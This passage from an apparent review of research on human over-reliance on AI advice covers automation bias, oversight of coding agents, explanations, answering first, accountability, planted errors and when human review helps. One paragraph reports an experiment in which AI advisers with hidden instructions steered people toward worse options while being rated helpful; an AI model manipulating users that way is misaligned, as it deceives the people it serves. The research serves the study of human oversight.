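The researchers registered their plan for analysing the data only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want, so registering late gives less protection. The delay can hardly explain the main result, because even if all 17 had followed the agent on every analytical decision, the other 33 would have followed it on about 79%. It matters more for the borderline results, where a small change in the analysis could alter the conclusion.

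The participants may also have done nothing wrong. Over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong answer, and here both options were defensible. A busy analyst with no strong view could let the agent choose, as they might let a colleague, and spend the time looking for coding errors instead. If neither option is better, letting the agent choose doesn't make the analysis worse on average.

But the choice could change what happened to the service, and the cooperative was paying an analyst to make it. A client who sees an expert's name on a recommendation will assume that the expert weighed the alternatives. The term "automation bias" can apply here, even without an error, if the agent's argument replaced the analyst's own judgement. The most likely cases are the 39% of decisions in which participants took no position and asked for no alternative. Some of those may not qualify, since a participant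 could have compared the options silently and agreed with the agent.

People can also miss this kind of steering when one option is clearly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option, and some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse one. These advisers raised the preference for the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet at least three quarters of their users called them helpful. The participants were not experts working in their own field, and these advisers, unlike Claude Code, were trying to mislead them.

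### Many teams with the same agent

One analyst who lets an AI agent choose between two defensible options may do little harm, but the consequences are greater if thousands of analysts use the same agent. When several teams analyse the same data separately and reach the same conclusion, readers infer that it does not depend on any one team's choices. If every team has accepted the same defaults, their agreement is much weaker evidence, as with the two Patriot batteries whose software made the same mistake about the same jet. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of this "false consensus", and that it could also make reviews of AI safety less independent.

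Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues point out that human social scientists who study the same hypothesis with the same data often choose different methods and reach different conclusions. The team is testing whether coding agents vary as much, using a well-known hypothesis about immigration and social policy. In a post about a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises the possibility that AI's analytical choices could "stamp our collective understanding" of society. This is still a concern rather than a finding, and the 91% figure comes from one model on one task.

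The defaults may also depend on a model's prior expectations. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical data under different descriptions. One description fitted the model's expectations, with alcohol as the possible cause of a disease, and another went against them. The model GLM-5.2 reached the same conclusion 88 percentage points more often under one description than under the other.

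The agent's choice of variables is part of the explanation. Adjusting for something that happens after the exposure, such as taking medication, can hide part of the exposure's effect. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions stated that the goal was the total effect, and to 54 when they also identified the variables that came after the exposure. More precise instructions help, but the analyst has to think about the choice beforehand to write them.

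Shared defaults are not always worse than human variety. People learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, so separate teams were never fully independent. An agent with fixed defaults may also make it harder for an analyst to try one method after another until one gives the desired result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) adds that researchers can replay an agent's choices, which they cannot do with a person who has already seen the data. They could run the agent many times and see how often it would have reported a different result. Rerunning the agent would not capture the choices of a human who reads the first result and asks for a different analysis.

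### Approving and interrupting agents

The trial took each participant about an hour, so it cannot show how people's checking changes over months of use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has data on this from people who use Claude Code, mostly for programming. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

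Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent, in which beginners approve each step in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

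This is plausible, but the number of interruptions does not show whether they came at the right moments. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some occurred because users already had all the help they needed. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks. The data do not include how often the agent failed or how many of its failures these users caught, so we cannot tell whether they were complacent.

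Some evidence suggests that less checking was justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may have missed some of the same problems as the staff.

People may be least involved in the tasks that are hardest to check. Anthropic also examined individual agent actions among customers who build products on its models, and found that a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications too and sometimes counted a human as involved when none was, so the real shares are probably lower. One reason for the difference is that nobody can easily approve every step of a task with hundreds of steps.

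Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35% of stops. This gives the user a clear chance to decide, but the agent has already selected and described the options, as it did in the farming task. The usage data do not show how often people took the approach it favoured.

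### Can overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much less optimistic about experienced users. They argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). This is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

The argument is that a user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each step, and the agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Meanwhile, they practise the underlying work less and lose the skill they need to notice mistakes, an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983.

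Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, even if no developer intends it. Such summaries and plans make careful review even less likely.

The evidence is uneven. For approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' accounts of their own work. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For the loss of skill, they draw on other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These studies don't show that programmers become worse at catching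 an agent's errors. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real settings are only beginning.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. Adapting may be harder for these reasons, but it could still work. Anthropic's users did change how they supervised the agent, though nobody knows whether the new method catches more errors or fewer.

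Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic agree more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic advises against rules that make people approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, for example by having them review a whole unit of work once the agent has finished it. They also want organisations to rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly work without AI, and prevent people from reviewing work they would benefit from approving.

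Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would provide the evidence missing from Anthropic's counts, though they acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse. The test would work for a coding mistake but not for the choice between yield per hectare and yield relative to cost, where there is no error to plant. For choices like that, an organisation could run the agent again with instructions to argue for the other option and see whether the analyst changes their recommendation.

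## Attempts to reduce over-reliance: explanations, answering first and accountability

Most attempts to reduce over-reliance change either what a system displays or the conditions in which people use it. Over-reliance also falls when people distrust all advice, so a better test of a remedy is how much more often people follow correct advice than wrong advice.

Suppose someone answering yes-or-no questions follows 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. After a warning about the system's mistakes, they follow 70% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but the gap is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the system is right nine times in ten, they now make 31 errors in 100 decisions instead of 15.

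### Explanations

A system can give reasons for its advice, in the hope that people will notice when the reasons are bad. Many early experiments found that people became more accurate when an AI explained itself. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was more accurate than the people in nearly all the experiments they reviewed, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

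Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words supporting the AI's answer. For the test questions, it was a short written argument, and the researchers had prepared one for every possible answer, right or wrong.

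On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious, and that people learned from the feedback after each review to rely on the AI less.

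Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that checking the explanations in such experiments takes about as much effort as doing the task. To judge an argument about a passage, for example, a person still has to read the passage. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

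They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They were also more accurate overall, so they had not just become more suspicious. Written directions ("left, up, right") were much harder to follow, and people who received them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but this group had only 15 people. Higher pay for correct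 answers also reduced over-reliance.

The highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because if it passes through a wall, the answer must be wrong. A real system could not colour its own mistakes blue unless it had already detected them. Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians image explanations, but these did not prevent the harm from a biased model, perhaps because clinicians still had to read the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis was right.

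### More detail about the advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use advice better when they can see what went into it. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right on 75% of the cars. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

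| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Gap between following right and wrong advice | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The gap hardly changed. People with the fuller display followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Following it every time would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%.

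Mishra and colleagues do not count the fall in rejected wrong advice as a detectable change, because differences of this size between the four groups could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the separate verdicts did harm is somewhat stronger. Taken together, the people who saw them rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

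The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed. On those cars, people who saw them rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who did not. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed, but participants could not know this, and agreement may well be a good sign outside the experiment. However, people did not treat conflict as a warning, as they should have if they took agreement as a good sign.

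Explanations may also reduce and increase over-reliance at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them explanations. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, which were in turn associated with more of these switches. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust, so this account of how explanations work is less certain than a direct comparison of the two groups would be.

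### Confidence displays

A confidence figure can direct people's attention to the advice most likely to be wrong, provided the system is less confident when it makes mistakes. This was true in the review tasks used by Bansal and colleagues, where the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews about which it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who checked only the less confident half would have looked at seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

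People who saw the AI's confidence scored 89% on the beer reviews. They would have scored the same if they had accepted the AI's answers on the half where it was confident and judged the rest alone with their usual accuracy. This match does not show that they followed that rule, and the reviews that were hard for the AI were probably harder for people too. Everyone who had the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the confidence figure.

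The AI's original confidence scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, so the researchers corrected them using other reviews before the experiment. An employer would have to correct the scores using its own cases, and probably do so again whenever the system or the cases changed. Even corrected scores don't help people spot mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

Bansal and colleagues also tried varying the explanation with the AI's confidence. The display gave evidence only for the AI's answer when confidence was high, and added evidence for the alternative when it was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so people who simply rejected its answers more often on those reviews would have rejected mostly right ones. Mishra and colleagues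 cite other experiments in which showing people how likely the advice was to be correct helped them tell good advice from bad.

### Answering first

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The usual method is to have them answer before they see the advice, so that it cannot anchor their first judgement and they have their own opinion to compare with it.

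Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other forms of cognitive forcing with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Depending on the forcing design, participants either answered before seeing the advice, had to click a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

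| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people without AI. It also did not significantly improve performance across all meals. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that participants followed its correct advice about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. The gap between following correct and wrong advice grew from about 8 points to 19. By this rough estimate, forcing did help people tell good advice from bad, but they also rejected more correct advice, which nearly cancelled the gain on the AI's mistakes.

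These results combine all three forms of forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment does not show how well answering first works alone. One comparison group also saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and this made no significant difference either.

Forcing people to wait 30 seconds per meal adds six and a half minutes over 13 meals, in a study that took participants about 15 minutes on average. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5. Buçinca and colleagues report that people least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance, but the average differences in liking and trust were small enough to be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, though this could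 just mean that people follow systems they trust.

The researchers also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. When they scored both the ingredient and the substitute, only those people improved significantly in cases where the AI was wrong. But when they scored the ingredient alone, those people improved by 21 points and the others by 17, so the gap may be small.

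### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested answering first, without other measures, on a medical task. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (doctors who practise under supervision) and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

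The researchers had edited the advice to simulate a system breaking down. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the graphs on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

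Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Answering first did not help. On the last ten, participants who answered before seeing the advice scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

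Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, the accuracy of first answers did not change significantly over the experiment, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline. On the last ten recordings the advice was always wrong, so it could only agree with a wrong first answer or contradict a right one. Whenever these participants changed an answer to match the AI, they therefore gave up a right answer that they had reached independently, as the method requires.

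Participants seem to have taken disagreement with the AI as evidence against themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell, although the answers were no worse, and the fall was clear by the third set of recordings, before the mismatched graphs appeared. Trust in the AI also fell, from 3.4 to 3.0 out of 5 across both groups, but Schlicker and colleagues found that this took longer. No group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so some of the loss of confidence may have come from the long series of difficult judgements.

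Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, believes the AI classifies 96% correctly and assumes their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the doctor should expect the AI to be right about 86% of the time. Answering first makes the disagreement visible, but it gives the doctor no new evidence about which of them is right.

The number of disagreements would have been a better clue. On the same assumptions, this doctor and the AI would disagree on about two recordings in ten at first, and on eight in ten once the AI was always wrong. A participant who kept count could have worked out that either the AI or their own hearing had suddenly become much worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to detect such a change, because they can monitor results across many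 patients.

A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and doctors normally know more about a patient than one heart sound, which could help them stick to a correct judgement. But a slower decline would be harder to notice, and doctors at work have other things to attend to. Schlicker and colleagues point out that answering first may take longer but could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which this experiment was too short to test.

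### Accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision have more reason to check the advice behind it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with students using an automated aid. Students who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

Instructions meant to make airline pilots feel accountable did not reduce over-reliance in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying at work. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

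*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their performance. This suggests that accountable students coped better with bad advice, although the total number of errors does not show how often they rejected good advice.

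Accountability probably works by making people look at the evidence. In the gauge experiments, a student who looked could see at once whether the aid was right, so more checking would have widened the gap between how often students followed right and wrong advice. The participants who listened to heart sounds had already examined the evidence and still deferred to the system. Making them more accountable might have led them to replay the recording, but it could also have made them more afraid to contradict a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

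It also matters which decisions people have to justify. If staff need a supervisor's approval to reject advice, as they sometimes did in Allegheny County, but not to accept it, accepting is the safer choice for them.

### Experiencing failures in training

Warnings are the simplest remedy, but the students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce errors, particularly if people experience the system's failures rather than just hear about them.

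Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the effect of a warning alone with that of a warning plus experience of the aid failing. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the experimenter told them afterwards if they had missed one.

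In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults. The latter group had also checked the system's readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, and the two groups did equally badly. A fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

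Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that experiencing the aid's failures in training made people check its advice more, though still not always enough. Trainers would therefore have to include each kind of failure they want people to catch. Instruction alone did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students, so people may learn to watch for missed alarms better by experiencing one.

Training with failures has an advantage over a general warning because it encourages people to look at readings that can show whether the aid is right. Similarly, the highlighted path in the mazes led people to the wall that proved the suggestion wrong. People who check this way can reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. The fuller display in the used-car experiment, by contrast, gave people more of the AI's opinions but no new evidence about the car.

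### Planted check cases

The students who had only received a warning learned quickly from the first real failure. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of them overlooked it, close to the 18% in the group with experience. At a real plant, though, the first missed alarm could cause an accident. An employer might get the same benefit more safely by planting errors among ordinary cases, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who supervise AI agents, and removing them before they do harm.

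Planted errors could also keep reminding staff of what they learned in training. Bahner and colleagues tested their students for 100 minutes on the day of the training, so their results do not show whether the effect would last through months of work with a reliable system. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases and an employer plants an error in one case in 50, staff have about 20 planted errors to find for every real one, which gives them a reason to keep looking even when the system almost never fails.

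This would take about 2% of their working time, plus the time to prepare the cases and make sure none reaches a patient or customer. Staff might also become too suspicious and reject good advice. To find out, the employer would have to record how often staff overrule the system when it is right, as well as how many planted errors they catch.

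## When a human check helps: dividing the work and the legal duty of oversight

A reviewer who spoils more right answers than they correct wrong ones makes the results worse than the system alone.

### The break-even condition

The joint-accuracy formula given earlier, a·c + (1 − a)·o, shows where the balance lies. The system alone has an accuracy of *a*, so a reviewer improves on it only if

(1 − a)·o > a·(1 − c)

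The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer catches an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer overrules a right answer. The doctor in the invented X-ray example caught 40 errors but overruled 45 right answers, and so got five fewer cases right than the system alone.

Suppose that doctor still follows 95% of correct advice and rejects 40% of wrong advice, but uses systems of different accuracy.

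| Per 10,000 yes-or-no cases | System 75% accurate | System 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 2,500 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 1,000 | 80 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 375 | 490 |
| Accuracy with the reviewer | 81.3% | 93.9% |

The same person raises the weaker system's accuracy by six points and lowers the stronger one's by four. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors can overrule up to 13% of the 75% system's right answers before lowering its accuracy, but only 0.8% of the 98% system's. Even a reviewer who caught every error could overrule only about 2% of the 98% system's right answers before making the results worse.

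A reviewer therefore needs much better evidence to overrule an accurate system. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's, would be right in 57% of disagreements with the 75% system but in fewer than 8% of disagreements with the 98% system. A difference of opinion is then a poor reason to overrule the more accurate system, and the reviewer needs further evidence, such as a test result the system did not have.

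In practice, the two rates would depend on the system's accuracy. People tend to check an accurate system less, so they would catch a smaller share of its errors but also overturn fewer correct answers. At the extreme, a reviewer who approves everything leaves the accuracy at 98%, so the time they spend reviewing achieves nothing.

### What the sum leaves out

The condition counts all errors equally, but in cancer screening a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. The reviewer of the 98% system turns about six right answers into wrong ones for each error they catch. The check is still worthwhile if a caught error would have done more than about six times as much harm as an error the reviewer introduces. If the reviewer's mistakes are the more harmful kind, the check is worse than it appears in the table.

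People may also want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy. Someone refused a benefit can ask an official why, and can appeal to a person with the power to change the decision. An appeal also differs from a routine check because the applicant usually brings new information, such as a missing payslip. But an organisation can offer appeals without having someone approve every decision beforehand.

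Another reason to keep a reviewer is that the system may suddenly fail. If the 98% system dropped to 50% accuracy, the reviewer in the table would add 1,750 right answers per 10,000 cases, but the same reviewer loses 410 when the system works normally. On these figures, the system would have to be broken about a fifth of the time for routine checking to increase the total number of right answers. A reviewer who noticed the failure and had the system switched off would help more, but most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that their classifier had broken down.

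### What combinations achieve in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare results from tasks with different scoring.

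People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two of the tasks they describe make a useful comparison, because the AI was 73% accurate on both and participants used the same interface.

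| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. On the birds, the AI made 27 errors per 100, and people corrected at least 17 of them. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the break-even condition was the same and the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to see in pictures of birds than in hotel reviews.

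The averages hide large differences between experiments. Researchers also choose tasks that suit an experiment, and employers may give people and AI different ones. The comparison with the better of the two assumes an employer knows in advance which is better, which requires testing both.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), based on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

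The second figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In addition, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies show the same pattern, which errors by the agents would be unlikely to explain.

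Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This does not show that explanations help people catch mistakes because, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their scores when the AI performs better than they do.

### Giving each case to one or the other

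In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. An alternative is to divide the work, so that the AI handles some cases or subtasks and people handle the rest.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw background information about the patient. The background information improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist tend to be right and wrong about the same cases.

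The researchers then calculated that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. This result depends on how these radiologists used this AI, so training or a better display could change it.

In an invented example, an AI is right on 99% of 800 easy cases and 75% of 200 hard ones, and a person is right on 85% of both. The AI alone gets 942 cases right. If the person reviews every case with the habits in the table above, the total falls to about 918. If the AI decides the easy cases and the person decides the hard ones without seeing the AI's answer, the total rises to 962, and the person handles only a fifth of the cases.

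The arrangement depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the person were right on only 70% of the hard cases, handing those over would lower the total to 932. Nobody would review the easy cases, so the eight errors among them would remain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person. It points out that systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and may have no way to hand over a case even when they detect uncertainty.

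The Swedish screening programme combined the two approaches. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist also read it.

Direct evidence for dividing the work is still limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when they divided the work. They present this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because those studies may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

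### Quiz teams that did better with AI

People can also do well by deciding case by case when to rely on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round or game, teams chose two AI teammates from a pool of agents that other people had built. On some questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave its final answer.

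The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by picking a correct AI whenever there was one. So the teams used the AIs' answers well and added knowledge of their own.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed help from an AI more often than they were misled. Teams with a wrong first answer failed to switch in 3.9% of 998 cases in which an AI had the right one. Teams with a right first answer switched away from it in 1.7% of 666 cases. This would make under-reliance a bigger problem than over-reliance, unlike in most of the experiments with planted errors.

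The breakdown by whether an AI agreed with the team gives a different picture.

| | At least one AI agreed with the team | Neither AI agreed with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong, right answer available: did not switch | 64.5% of 31 | 2.0% of 967 |
| Team right: switched | 0.5% of 604 | 12.9% of 62 |

In 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right, at least one AI had agreed with it, so the team had little reason to change its answer. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up a right answer about one time in eight and a wrong answer almost every time. The overall rate of over-reliance was therefore low largely because the two AIs seldom both contradicted a team that was right. About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one AI supported the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one.

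These rates are approximate. The two groups add up to 1,664 cases, but the tournaments recorded only 1,440 such answers, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 12.9% also comes from only about eight switches, because there were few cases in which both AIs contradicted a team that was right.

Unlike most people in the earlier experiments, the players usually knew whether they knew the answer. They were confident in 95% of their right answers and unsure of 82% of their wrong ones. The break-even condition requires this ability, because people who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can accept corrections without giving up many right answers. The result also fits the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues about people who are good at a task, although these players were less accurate than the AI on average.

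The question writers had helped by looking for questions that people and AI would find hard in different ways. The agents also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each agent answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. The same players would have had far less to add to an agent that was right 98% of the time.

Another part of the tournament tested delegation. On questions that anyone could interrupt to answer, an AI could answer for its team without asking, and a wrong answer meant the team could not try again. Teams could silence an AI they did not trust. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so than they would have by leaving the AIs on, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than they should have, often after the AI had already lost the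 team points. The teams learned at once whether each answer was right. An office that learns this months later would probably take much longer to stop giving work to a failing system.

### Losing the skill to check

Handing over work can also make people worse at it, as Bainbridge expected in 1983. A study of colonoscopy gives some of the first evidence of this with medical AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

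Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun to use such a system routinely. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the AI caused the whole difference, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

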